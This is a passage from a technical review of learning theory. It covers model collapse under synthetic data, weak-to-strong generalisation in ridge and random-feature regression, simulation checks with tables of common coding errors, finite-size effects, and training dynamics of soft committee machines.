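which is smallest at λ = σ² + va. For generation 4 at α = 2, where v = 0.75, the error is 1 without a penalty, 0.70 with λ = 0.25 and 0.54 with λ = 1.4. Dohmatob and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for inputs whose strengths follow a power law. In their experiments on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the penalty that is best for clean data led to errors that no longer fell steadily as the sample grew.

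*Position* (2025) shows for regression that whether a case counts as collapse depends on the definition. If collapse means that the error grows without limit, repeated retraining collapses at α = 2 but not at α = 0.5 with fresh inputs, even though the student in the second case retains nothing of the teacher.

### Keeping the original data

These calculations discard the old data at every generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens when each student trains on the original data plus everything that earlier students have generated. They reuse the same inputs in every generation and assume α above 1. The least-squares fit to k sets of labels on the same inputs is the average of the k separate fits. The first k − 1 sets average to the previous student, and the newest set gives the previous student plus new noise. The new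 noise therefore enters with weight 1/k, and adds only 1/k² as much to the error as it would alone:

E = [σ²/(α − 1)] × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²).

The sum never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64). At α = 2 and σ² = 0.25, the error rises from 0.25 towards 0.41. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this bound beyond linear regression.

The bound shows only that the error does not diverge. With k times as many genuine labels, the error would fall towards zero, so the generated labels add nothing useful in this setting. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) applies this stricter comparison with genuine labels, and finds that collapse persists unless the synthetic share of the data vanishes. In the linear model, this is because least squares on unlimited data converges to (1 − p)w* + pb when a fixed labeller supplies a share p of the labels. The error of that limit is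 p²E_b. If the labeller's error is 0.25, the remaining error is 0.0625 when half the labels are synthetic and 0.0025 when one tenth are.

Changing the order of the training data can remove this floor. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds that one-pass training on a mixture collapses in the strong sense, but a simple two-stage protocol avoids this. The one-pass equation for E suggests why order matters. When the student finishes training on genuine labels, the influence of its earlier weights decays exponentially, including anything it learned from the labeller.

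Synthetic labels can even help if genuine ones keep arriving and the old ones are no longer available. Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, consider α below 1 with fixed inputs. Each generation fits a weighted average of new genuine labels, with weight m, and labels from the previous student, with weight 1 − m. If s is the long-run noise in the student's fit, in units of σ², then one more generation must leave it unchanged:

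s = m² + (1 − m)²(1 + s).

The solution is smallest at m = 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, where s is also 0.618. At α = 0.5 and σ² = 0.25, the error is then 0.65, compared with 0.75 for a student trained only on the newest genuine labels. The previous student helps because it carries an average of earlier genuine labels, so storing those labels would work better. With a ridge penalty, Garg and colleagues find that the best weight on genuine labels is at least one half in the cases they analyse.

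*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies regression models that train on one another's outputs. It finds that if the models would perform comparably on genuine data, whether a model collapses depends only on its position in the network of who learns from whom.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of short children's stories. Replacing the data at each generation raised the test loss each time, as the linear model predicts. When all the data were kept, the loss stayed the same or fell, whereas the linear formula predicts a modest rise. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the generated text less random, made the loss rise faster, whereas less label noise always slows the rise in error in the linear model. This is likely because a low temperature distorts the distribution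 of the text, while the linear model's label noise averages to zero and causes no comparable distortion. The original stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment does not compare human with synthetic text.

### Correcting a labeller with too small a penalty

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2, and in some settings GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation. Moniri and Hassani's *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that it can happen in ridge regression even when both models have the same inputs and the student is trained without true labels.

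In the simplest case, the student has unlimited noise-free labels from the labeller, and a ridge penalty multiplies the labeller's weights by a factor below 1. This shrinking lowers the test error only if Q_b is greater than R_b, which for a ridge labeller means that the labeller's own penalty is below σ². If Q_b is less than R_b, the labeller's weights are too small, and the student's penalty cannot enlarge them.

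An unpenalised labeller with α = 2 and σ² = 0.25 has R_b = 1, Q_b = 1.25 and an error of 0.25. A student trained on unlimited labels from it can reach an error of 0.20. With only 2d fresh inputs, the student's best penalty is about 0.18, which gives an error of 0.219. Training the labeller itself with λ = 0.25 would have given 0.175, so the student only partly makes up for the labeller's missing penalty.

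If the student has more examples than inputs, some small penalty always improves on an under-penalised labeller. With fewer examples, the student also loses part of the signal. Let α_s be the student's own sample ratio. Optimising the formulas for R and Q over the penalty shows that the student can then win only if

Q_b/R_b > 4/(3 − √(1 − α_s)).

The right-hand side is at least 4/3, so no such student can have a lower error than the labeller in the example. Moniri and Hassani also find that a student with too few examples needs a sufficiently under-penalised labeller to improve on it, but the inequality printed in their theorem seems to have sign errors. For a labeller with α = 4, σ² = 4 and no penalty, the printed inequality rules out any improvement at α_s = 0.832. But the overlaps give an error of 1.28 for the student, even without a penalty, and 1.33 for the labeller.

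No student can improve on a ridge labeller with λ = σ², on average over Gaussian teachers. This labeller is the best estimate of the teacher given its training data, and the student's fresh inputs contain no further information about w*. To do better, the student needs information that the labeller lacks. Moniri and Hassani model this with a student whose penalty is weaker along one direction, representing a feature learned in pretraining. When this direction is close enough to the teacher's, the student can beat even a perfectly tuned labeller. This setup is closer to the GPT-4 experiment than plain ridge is, but it assumes that pretraining found a useful direction and does not explain how.

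### A limited number of labels

A shortage of labels can do the work of a penalty. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study students and labellers that both train without a penalty. With at least d noise-free labels, the student copies its labeller. With fewer, and inputs of equal strength, its error is

E = (1 − α_s) + α_sE_b,

a weighted average of the labeller's error and 1. Zeinalpour and Najafi say that no improvement is possible in this case. The formula allows one exception, when the labeller is worse than always outputting zero, but then the student is too.

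If the inputs are stronger in some directions than in others, the student keeps more of the labeller's weights along the strong directions, which can remove more error than signal. In the earlier example, half the directions have strength 1.8/d and half have strength 0.2/d, and the teacher has similar weights everywhere. An unpenalised labeller with α = 0.5 then has an error of 0.717. A student has an error of 0.742 with 0.5d labels, 0.712 with 0.7d, and 0.717 with d or more. The student therefore improves on the labeller by less than 1%, and only with an intermediate number of labels.

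When the strength of the i-th direction falls as 1/iᵃ, Zeinalpour and Najafi find that the student wins at every fixed ratio α_s below 1 if a is between 1 and 2. For somewhat larger a, it wins only above a critical ratio. They assume that the teacher has random weights of equal variance and that the labeller has fewer examples than inputs. They also point to a similar pattern in experiments on language models, where additional labels from a weaker model eventually stopped helping, but those experiments don't establish the same cause.

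### Averaging over a changing labeller

A student can also reach a lower error than its labeller by training slowly while the labeller keeps moving. In Miyoshi and Okada's model, the labeller learns from the teacher in one pass with a fixed step size, so noise keeps it moving around the teacher indefinitely. The student learns from the labeller's current outputs. Both end with an overlap of 1 with the teacher, so their errors differ only through their lengths. With a labeller step size of 1 and the noise levels in their simulations, their equations give the labeller a noise-free error of 0.5. A student with step size 0.3 reaches 0.14 because it averages over many positions of the labeller. The student has a higher error than the labeller if its step size is above about 0.67.

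*Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning for Ensemble Teachers* finds a similar benefit from using several labellers. For step sizes below 1, the student's error falls as the number and variety of labellers increase. The advantage may not last if the labeller cannot represent the true rule. In *Statistical Mechanics of On-line Learning*, Urakami, Miyoshi and Okada replaced the linear teacher with one whose output is not a monotonic function of its weighted sum, and found that the student beat its labeller only temporarily. None of these results covers a single labeller with fixed weights, which is the usual case when one language model labels data for another.

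### Random features and faster scaling

The ridge examples lower the error by a modest factor. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask whether a student's error can also fall faster as the labeller's data set grows. The student and the labeller each compute many fixed random functions of the input, called random features, and train only the weights on them. The strengths of the underlying directions and the teacher's weights along them follow power laws.

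In this setting a model learns roughly the K strongest directions, where K depends on its number of examples, number of features and penalty. A larger K captures more of the teacher's signal but also more noise. For example, suppose the strength of direction i falls as 1/i² and its share of the teacher's signal falls as 1/i³. A labeller trained on n = 1,000,000 noisy examples with too small a penalty might fit K = 63,000 directions, which gives it an error from noise of order K/n = 0.063. A student that learns only the first 100 of these directions has an error from noise of order 100/n = 0.0001 and a similar error from the signal it misses.

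If the labeller's K grows as n^0.8, its error falls only as n^(−0.2). A student's error falls as n^(−2/3), the best possible rate for this problem, when the student's K grows as n^(1/3). Wu and colleagues show that a student can reach this rate even when the labeller's error does not fall as n grows. In their simulations with 20,000 dimensions, the errors closely followed the predicted rates.

Here too, the student only corrects bad tuning, so no student in this family improves the rate if the labeller's penalty and number of features are already optimal. When the gain comes from removing noise and the student has unlimited labels, the student must have *fewer* features than its labeller, the opposite of GPT-4 learning from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues also find a regime where a student with more features than its labeller improves the rate by recovering signal the labeller missed, even when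 the labeller trained on clean labels. This requires that the labeller has too few features and that the teacher is fairly smooth.

The proof assumes that the features behave regularly, and it gives the student's error only up to an additive term, which can exceed the error when the error is very small. The formulas matched experiments on MNIST, but those experiments still used fixed random features, so the result does not cover language models that learn new features during training.

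A student can stop training early instead of using a penalty. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses such a student when the labeller was trained on unlimited genuine data and errs only because it has a limited number of features. It derives explicit formulas for the errors of the labeller and the student, but leaves open how closely these formulas describe actual random-feature regression.

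## Checking a calculation by simulation

Calculating R and Q involves many factors of 2, n and d, and an error in one of them can still give a plausible curve. A simulation with about 100 inputs takes seconds and catches most of these errors. It also shows how much a student of realistic size differs from the high-dimensional limit.

### The procedure

```
choose d, n, σ², λ and the number of seeds
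for each seed:
    w* = d standard normal numbers, rescaled so that w*·w* = d
    X  = n × d standard normal numbers, divided by √d
    y  = Xw* + σ × (n standard normal numbers)
    w  = solution of (XᵀX + λI)w = Xᵀy
         (for λ = 0, the shortest least-squares solution)
    R  = w*·w / d
    Q  = w·w / d
    X′ = 2,000 fresh inputs, drawn like the rows of X
    E  = mean of (X′w* − X′w)²
average R, Q and E over the seeds, with standard errors
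repeat for other values of n
plot the averages on top of the predicted curves
```

A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so each seed gives a new teacher and a new training set.

For uncorrelated inputs, 1 + Q − 2R gives each student's exact test error E. Measuring the error on fresh inputs checks whether the inputs in the code have the scale that this formula assumes. For Gaussian inputs, the difference between the teacher's and student's outputs is Gaussian, so its square has a standard deviation of √2 times E. With 2,000 fresh inputs, the measured E is therefore within about 3% of the true value for one student, and the average over 100 seeds is ten times more precise. Barber (1996), in *Finite Size Effects in Neural Network Algorithms*, found that the factor √2 still holds, up to corrections of order 1/d, when the training set is random too.

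### Why E alone is not enough

Since E = 1 + Q − 2R, an error in Q cancels an error in R that has the same sign and is half as large. The table uses the ridge formulas to show how some common mistakes affect R, Q and E for a student with d = 100, n = 150, σ² = 0.25 and λ = 0.25. Except in the last row, R and Q are dot products of the weights and E comes from fresh inputs.

| Version of the simulation | R | Q | E |
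|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| ½ on the squared errors in the loss, not on the penalty | 0.634 | 0.542 | 0.275 |
| ½ on the penalty, not on the squared errors | 0.841 | 0.952 | 0.271 |
| ½ in the definition of the test error | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.125 |
| Label noise counted in the test error | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| Inputs of variance 1/√d instead of 1/d | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.439 |
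| Squared errors averaged over n, penalty unchanged | 0.038 | 0.003 | 0.927 |
| All three averages taken over the training inputs | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

Suppose the formula has the factor of ½ on the penalty and the code has it on the squared errors. The two values of E then differ by 0.004, about one standard error for 100 seeds, so the curves seem to agree. But the two values of Q are 0.95 and 0.54. E barely changes because λ = 0.25 minimizes E at this noise level, and E is flat near its minimum. R and Q have no minimum there, so they change much more.

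Halving the test error gives E = 0.125, and so does measuring the error on the training inputs. R and Q also distinguish these two cases.

### How each mistake shows

A factor of ½ on both terms of the loss leaves the final student unchanged. A ½ on only one term changes the effective penalty by a factor of 2, so the best λ appears to be σ²/2 or 2σ². This mistake has no effect at λ = 0, so at least one test should include a penalty. A ½ on both terms does change the training curves, because gradient descent runs twice as fast without it. A ½ in the test error halves the curve, and a student with zero weights then has an error of 0.5. Barber omits this factor so that the error without any examples is 1, whereas Sollich keeps it.

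If the simulation includes label noise in the test error, E is higher than the calculated value by σ² at every n, while R and Q still match the calculation. With plenty of data, E levels off at σ² instead of going to zero.

**Standard deviation and variance.** Most random number generators ask for a standard deviation, which is 1/√d here, but the second number in N(0, s) is usually a variance. If the inputs have variance 1/√d, the teacher's output has variance √d instead of 1. The noise and the penalty are too weak by a factor of √d relative to the signal, so R and Q look too good. At d = 100, the dot products give 1 + Q − 2R = 0.044 and the fresh inputs give 0.439, ten times as much. But for an unpenalised student with n above d, the fresh inputs give exactly the right E, because the larger inputs cancel the smaller errors in the weights. The quickest check is to print the average of y*²,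 which should be close to 1.

If the loss averages the squared errors over the examples instead of summing them, the effective penalty is nλ. The student's weights are then far too small, and the best λ appears to be σ²/n. Zhu and Lu write the penalty as nλ and use inputs of variance 1, so the λ used here is α times theirs.

If a simulation mistakenly measures test error on the training inputs, the clearest sign is that the error curve has no peak near n = d. For an unpenalised student with n above d, *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025) gives the average squared difference from the noise-free teacher on the training inputs as σ²d/n. When n is below d, it is σ², because the student reproduces the noise in every label. At d = 100, n = 110 and σ² = 0.25, this error is 0.23, while the average error on new inputs is 2.78.

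### A paper with mixed conventions

The 2021 preprint by Pezeshki and colleagues contains several of these traps. In its first equation, the inputs are drawn from N(0, 1/√d). The label noise is written as N(0, σ²), where the second number is a variance, so a reader would naturally give the inputs a variance of 1/√d. But the preprint's formulas for R and Q hold only if that variance is 1/d.

The teacher's squared length also differs between the main text, where it is about d because each weight has variance 1, and an appendix, which sets it to 1. With inputs of variance 1/d, the appendix's teacher would have an output variance of 1/d. At d = 100, a noise variance of 0.25 would then be 25 times the signal variance.

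The printed training loss is

(1/2n)Σ(y − ŷ)² + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The printed loss includes a factor of 1/n, but the gradient steps and the ridge solution that follow leave it out. Coding the printed loss with λ = 0.25 and n = 150 therefore gives the row of the table with R = 0.038. Without a penalty, the 1/n leaves the final student unchanged but makes gradient descent 150 times slower than the formulas predict. The version to simulate has inputs of variance 1/d, a teacher of squared length d and the loss without 1/n. The preprint's shortcut formulas also double-count examples, a separate error that a simulation with n below d would reveal.

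### How large d must be

When a simulation and a formula disagree slightly, repeating the comparison at d = 100 and d = 400 with the same α helps identify the cause. A discrepancy in the averages due to finite size shrinks by about a factor of four, while one due to a wrong factor of 2 does not shrink.

For Gaussian inputs and no penalty, exact averages exist at any size. Leo Breiman and David Freedman found them for n above d in 1983, and Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, added the case of n below d. They count the label noise in the test error. Without it, their results are

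- E = σ²d/(n − d − 1) for n above d + 1,
- E = (1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n − 1) for n below d − 1.

The average R is exactly 1 in the first case and n/d in the second. Both values are the same as in the limit, so the finite-size correction comes entirely from Q.

When n is above d, the denominator comes from the distance between one column of X and the span of the other d − 1 columns. The noise variance of that column's weight is proportional to the reciprocal of the squared distance. The other columns leave n − d + 1 free directions, so the squared distance, in units of 1/d, is a sum of n − d + 1 squared standard normal variables. This sum has a chi-squared distribution with k = n − d + 1 degrees of freedom, and its reciprocal has mean 1/(k − 2) = 1/(n − d − 1). When n is below d, the rows take the place of the columns.

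The same distribution gives the spread between seeds. For n at or above d,

E = σ²A/B,

where A and B are independent chi-squared numbers with d and n − d + 1 degrees of freedom. The table gives results for d = 100 and σ² = 0.25.

| n | E in the limit | Exact average | Standard deviation between seeds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.750 | 0.7551 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 90 | 2.35 | 2.60 | 1.40 | 2.26 |
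| 100 | infinite | infinite | infinite | 55 |
| 102 | 12.5 | 25 | infinite | 10.5 |
| 110 | 2.50 | 2.78 | 1.55 | 2.40 |
| 200 | 0.250 | 0.2525 | 0.051 | 0.248 |

At n = 200, it would take about 1,600 seeds for the gap between the exact average and the limit to reach two standard errors, so d = 100 is large enough for most purposes at this sample ratio. When n > d, the relative gap is 1/(n − d − 1). Keeping it to 1% requires a d of about 100 at α = 2, but about 1,000 at α = 1.1.

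For ridge regression, Sollich calculated the first correction to the limit, which is of order 1/d. The critical size is the d at which this correction would be as large as the limiting error. It is at most 1/(1 − α) for α below 1 and (3α + 1)/[α(α − 1)] for α above 1. It is therefore less than 5 for α under 0.8 or over 1.72, whatever the noise and penalty. For these α, the first correction at d = 100 is less than 5% of the limiting error. With λ above 2, the critical size is below 1/3.

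The correction to the response function is

g²(1 − λg)/(1 + λg²)², divided by d.

With n = d = 100 and λ = σ² = 0.25, the finite-size correction raises E only from 0.390 to 0.392, so a penalised student at n = d is a good test of a calculation. Training curves need more care at long times, because Sollich also found that the eigenvalues spread more widely at finite d. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore lower than in the limit, which slows the last stage of training.

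### Averages that never settle

Without a penalty, the exact average of E is infinite at n = d − 1, d and d + 1. A simulation still gives a finite average, but its value depends on the number of seeds.

At n = d, B is the square of a standard normal variable, which is often close to zero. The average of E over N seeds is then typically about N times as large as E from one seed. At d = 100 and σ² = 0.25, the median of E is 55 for one seed, and the median of the average over 100 seeds is about 5,500.

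R doesn't converge either at n = d, where it equals 1 plus σ times the ratio of two independent standard normal numbers. An average of any number of independent ratios like this has the same distribution as a single one. With σ = 0.5, half of all seeds give R between 0.5 and 1.5, and so do half of all averages over a million seeds. This distribution doesn't depend on d, so R is not self-averaging at n = d.

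The cause is the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX. Alan Edelman showed that, for a large square Gaussian matrix, this eigenvalue is below t/d² with probability 1 − exp(−t/2 − √t), or about √t for small t. In *Random matrices*, Tao and Vu (2009) proved that the same law holds for many other input distributions, including inputs of ±1/√d, so switching to ±1 inputs does not fix the problem. In their simulation of 150,000 matrices of size 100 × 100, the curves for Gaussian and ±1 entries overlapped completely.

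Standard errors are invalid over a slightly wider range of n than averages are. Barber's exact variance is finite only if n and d differ by more than 3. At n = 102 the average exists but the variance is infinite, so the usual error bars are meaningless, and most seeds give a value less than half the average.

Close to n = d, it is better to report the median and quartiles, which settle as the number of seeds grows. At n = d = 100 and σ² = 0.25, the quartiles of E are about 19 and 245. The formula σ²A/B predicts the median and both quartiles, so one can still compare theory and simulation. Alternatively, one can add a fixed ridge penalty, which makes every average finite, and compare the results with the ridge formulas.

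## Students with hidden units

A linear student has one list of weights, while a network with a hidden layer has one list for each hidden unit. R and Q become matrices of overlaps between pairs of units. If the network has few hidden units, the test error is still an explicit function of these overlaps, and one can follow them through one-pass training. Wide networks have too many overlaps for this, so researchers have recently looked for shorter descriptions.

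### Overlap matrices

Let the teacher have M hidden units. Unit m computes the weighted sum h*_m = w*_m·x and passes it through a nonlinear function g, called the activation function. The network's output is the total:

y* = g(h*₁) + g(h*₂) + … + g(h*_M).

The student has K hidden units with weights w₁, …, w_K and weighted sums h_k = w_k·x, and adds up its units in the same way. Physicists call this network a soft committee machine. Three matrices describe the pair:

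- R_km = w_k·w*_m/d, the overlap of student unit k with teacher unit m,
- Q_kl = w_k·w_l/d, the overlap of student units k and l,
- T_mn = w*_m·w*_n/d, the overlap of teacher units m and n, which never changes.

Below, the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and each has squared length d, so T is the identity matrix.

If g(h) = h, the network is a linear student with weights w₁ + … + w_K, and the test error depends only on the sums of the matrix entries. If g is nonlinear, the test error also depends on the individual entries, but not on how the units are numbered. For example, if student unit 1 copies teacher unit 2 and student unit 2 copies teacher unit 1, then R has zeros on its diagonal, but the test error is zero.

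### The error as a sum of arcsines

All K + M weighted sums use the same input, so for new Gaussian inputs they are jointly Gaussian, as in the case of one unit each. The entries of R, Q and T are their covariances. The error formula holds even though the outputs y* and ŷ are generally not Gaussian.

Expanding (y* − ŷ)² gives products of two activations, so the error needs only the average of g(a)g(b) for a Gaussian pair a and b. This average has a simple form for g(h) = erf(h/√2), an S-shaped function similar to tanh. If s is an independent standard normal number, g(h) is the average of sign(h + s). The average of g(a)g(b) is therefore the average product of the signs of a + s and b + t, where t is a second such number. As with sign outputs, two sums at an angle θ have different signs with probability θ/π, so the product averages 1 − 2θ/π. Adding s and t raises the variances of a and b by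 1 and leaves their covariance unchanged, which gives

⟨g(a)g(b)⟩ = (2/π) arcsin{⟨ab⟩/√[(1 + ⟨a²⟩)(1 + ⟨b²⟩)]}.

Summing over all pairs of units gives the test error:

E = (2/π) { Σ arcsin[Q_kl/√((1 + Q_kk)(1 + Q_ll))]
 + Σ arcsin[T_mn/√((1 + T_mm)(1 + T_nn))]
 − 2 Σ arcsin[R_km/√((1 + Q_kk)(1 + T_mm))] }.

Saad and Solla include a factor of ½ in the error, so their formula starts with 1/π.

### One student unit and one teacher unit

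With K = M = 1, the formula becomes

E = (2/π) { arcsin[Q/(1 + Q)] + π/6 − 2 arcsin[R/√(2(1 + Q))] }.

For the student from the linear examples, with R = 0.5 and Q = 0.75, the three terms in the braces are 0.443, 0.524 and −0.541. They add up to 0.425, and multiplying by 2/π gives E = 0.271. The table compares this error with those of other students.

| Student | R | Q | E, linear units | E, error-function units |
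|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Example student | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.271 |
| Teacher's direction, half its length | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.052 |
| Teacher's direction, twice its length | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.052 |
| Equal to the teacher | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A linear student whose weights are twice the teacher's has the same test error as one whose weights are all zero. With error-function units, a student whose weights are twice the teacher's has exactly the same test error as one whose weights are half the teacher's. The output of an error-function unit can't exceed 1, which limits how much excess length can increase the error.

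### Training and the unspecialised plateau

In one-pass training, each example changes the weights of student unit k by ηδ_k x, where

δ_k = g′(h_k)(y − ŷ).

The factor g′(h_k) is the only difference from the linear update. Taking dot products as before gives

dR_km/dτ = η⟨δ_k h*_m⟩,

dQ_kl/dτ = η⟨δ_k h_l⟩ + η⟨δ_l h_k⟩ + η²⟨δ_k δ_l⟩,

where τ is again the number of examples so far divided by d. The averages involve at most four of the Gaussian sums at a time, and for the error function they all have closed forms.

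Saad and Solla solved these equations numerically for K = M = 3 and η = 0.1, without label noise. The error fell quickly, stayed almost constant for a long time, and then fell to zero. On this plateau, every student unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit. For K = M and small η, the matrices settle at

Q_kl = 1/(2K − 1) and R_km = 1/√(K(2K − 1))

for all pairs of units. With three units, these values are 0.2 and 0.258. The three student units are then identical, and each one points along the sum of the teacher's weight vectors. The error formula gives E = 0.041, compared with 1 for a student with zero weights.

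So the student has already learned most of the rule by the time it reaches the plateau. When K is large, the weighted sums on the plateau are so small that the activation function is nearly linear over their range, and the network acts like the best linear student. Such a student is left with an error of G − H² for each teacher unit, in the notation used earlier for nonlinear teachers. This is 1/3 − 1/π ≈ 0.015, or 4.5% of the variance of the teacher's output. To remove this error, the student units must specialise, each aligning with a different teacher unit.

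The plateau is unstable. If a student unit's overlap with one teacher unit is slightly larger than with the others, the difference grows. It grows slowly because at first the gain from the favoured teacher unit cancels the loss from the others, leaving the error unchanged to first order. The time for the difference to grow by a factor of e is

τ = (π/2K) √(2K − 1) (2K + 1)^(3/2)/η,

which is about 217 for K = 3 and η = 0.1 and approaches 2πK/η for large K.

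The length of the plateau also depends on how asymmetric the student is at the start. Random initial weights give overlaps of about 1/√d, so making d a hundred times larger adds roughly 500 to τ. Saad and Solla started with overlaps below 10⁻¹², much smaller than random weights would give in a network with hundreds of inputs, so their plateau is exceptionally long. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) finds that when the student has more units than the teacher, the length of the plateau is also proportional to the number of student units, K.

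A larger step size η shortens the plateau but raises the error there, because each update also adds weight in directions unrelated to the teacher. With three units, every 0.01 this weight adds to the diagonal entries of Q raises E by about 0.016. After specialisation, the error decays exponentially to zero if η is below √3π/(K + 0.34), or 1.63 for K = 3. A student with fewer units than its teacher can't reach zero error. When K is large, each missing unit adds about 0.015 to the error, as if the student could match only the linear part of that unit.

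### Label noise and surplus units

Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, studied students with more hidden units than they need. They added Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the teacher's output and trained the student in one pass over the data with a fixed step size. They proved that the order parameters follow the deterministic equations, with deviations of order 1/√d. The proof requires a finite number of hidden units and a bounded activation function with bounded first and second derivatives. The error function meets the conditions on the activation, but linear units and ReLU, max(0, x), do not.

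When they trained only the first layer and fixed every output weight at 1, extra units increased the final error. For error-function units, weak noise and small steps, it is

E = (ησ²/π)[(K − M) + M/√3].

With M = 2 and η = 0.05, this gives 0.018σ² for two student units and 0.066σ² for five. Two of the five units copy the teacher. The other three have nothing to learn, but the label noise keeps moving their weights around zero, so their random outputs add to the error. A surplus unit adds √3 times as much error as a useful one, because the error function is steepest at zero, where a given error in the weights changes the output most.

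The same thing happens with linear units. All K units then receive the same update, so the network behaves like a single linear student with step size ηK, and the earlier one-pass formula becomes

E = ησ²K/(2 − ηK).

Predictions for both types of unit matched single training runs with 784 inputs. In experiments with ReLU units, the error also grew in proportion to the number of surplus units. Weight decay never helped the oversized students, and the error depended on student size in the same way when images of handwritten digits replaced the Gaussian inputs. But the conclusion depends on having plenty of fresh data. When Goldt and colleagues reused a small training set, a student with more units than the teacher reached the lowest final error.

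Training both layers reversed the result for error-function units. Because the output weights could now adjust, several student units shared one teacher unit, with output weights that added up to the teacher's, and the student averaged several noisy estimates of that unit. For M = 1 and small steps, the test error falls as 1/K. In linear and ReLU networks, the test error stayed roughly constant as K increased. Large students with error-function units could also get stuck for a long time with their units unevenly divided among the teacher's.

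Label noise has little effect until the student leaves the plateau, as Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) observed in *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks*, an earlier version of this work. This is because noise enters the equations only through terms in η², which take longer to build up. The earlier version also attributes specialisation to these terms, but they can't be the whole explanation, since Saad and Solla's instability appears without them.

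### Too many overlaps

R has KM entries and Q has K(K + 1)/2 distinct entries. Together that is 26 numbers for K = M = 4, but about 1.5 million for K = M = 1,000. With 1,000 inputs, a student of that size has only a million weights, so using the overlaps no longer simplifies the problem. If all units of the same kind have equal overlaps, eight numbers are enough, and Goldt and colleagues calculated the final errors this way. In practice, though, student units start with different random overlaps, and these differences determine which teacher unit each one will come to match.

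In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) follow the distribution of the overlaps instead of each overlap. They let the number of units grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d, and give teacher and student equal numbers of units, fixed output weights and no label noise. Before specialisation, the overlaps between student and teacher units are all of order 1/√d and have a nearly Gaussian distribution. The sum of the overlaps and the sum of their squares are then enough to predict the error. The first sum measures how well the student has learned the linear part of the teacher's rule, which takes on the order of d examples. The second measures how well it has learned the quadratic part, which takes on the order of d² examples. The predicted errors closely matched simulations with 400 units and 100 inputs.

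The description fails when the units specialise, because some overlaps then grow to order 1 and separate from the rest, but Zhou, Barbier and Goldt can still estimate when this happens. At a fixed step size and ignoring logarithmic factors, specialisation takes about K^2.5 examples for tanh units and K³ for ReLU units. The timing agreed with this theory in simulations with polynomial activation functions and up to 560 units and inputs. Their ReLU students did not always recover the teacher, because a unit could align with the exact opposite of a teacher unit and stay there.

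### How much data specialisation needs

One-pass training may use many more examples than necessary, so several groups have calculated what a student can learn from a fixed training set. Nwemadji, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, applied the replica method to students that minimise a training loss with weight decay. Their networks are narrow, meaning they have many hidden units but far fewer than inputs. The student is given the teacher's output weights, and each overlap matrix then needs only one value on the diagonal and another off it. The theory covers general activation functions and losses.

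In this theory, the student specialises once the number of examples passes a threshold proportional to the number of weights. With few examples and little randomness in training, the student *memorises*, meaning its units become different from one another without aligning with the teacher's. As the weight decay goes to zero, the threshold for noise-free labels approaches one example per weight.

Nwemadji and colleagues tested the theory on networks with 10 hidden units and 500 inputs, using one data set for each comparison. The predicted errors and overlaps agreed well with the simulations, but gradient descent from random weights needed more data than the theory requires to find the specialised solution, about 2.3 examples per weight for ReLU and 2.5 for the error function. Replica symmetry is not guaranteed to hold because the loss is not convex, and breaking it may partly explain why random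 starts have difficulty.

The gap between the best possible student and the one an algorithm finds can be much larger in wide networks. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) studied the Bayes-optimal student in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*. This student averages over all teachers compatible with the data, as the ridge student with λ = σ² does in the linear model. The number of hidden units grows in proportion to the number of inputs d, and the number of examples grows as d². With little data, the student learns only combinations of the teacher's weights. Once the amount of data passes a threshold, the student specialises and its error drops.

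This threshold is at n = 5.54d², or about 11 examples per weight, for ReLU units, Gaussian weights, half as many hidden units as inputs and a noise variance of 0.1. The theory assumes that the outputs of the teacher and of students compatible with the data are jointly Gaussian. This is plausible when each output is a sum over many units, but Barbier and colleagues could not prove it. Their simulations with 150 inputs, averaged over 9 or 16 training sets, agreed well with the predictions.

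In several of these tests, however, the sampling algorithm reached the specialised solution only when it started near the teacher's weights. In others, training from a random start also approached it, but the time required seemed to grow exponentially with d. Practical training may therefore not reach the specialised error. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on deeper networks, reports that the layers closest to the input specialise first.

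The number of hidden units may matter less in other settings. In *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025), the learning curves for 10 and for a million hidden units coincide after the student leaves the plateau.

### Auxiliary tasks

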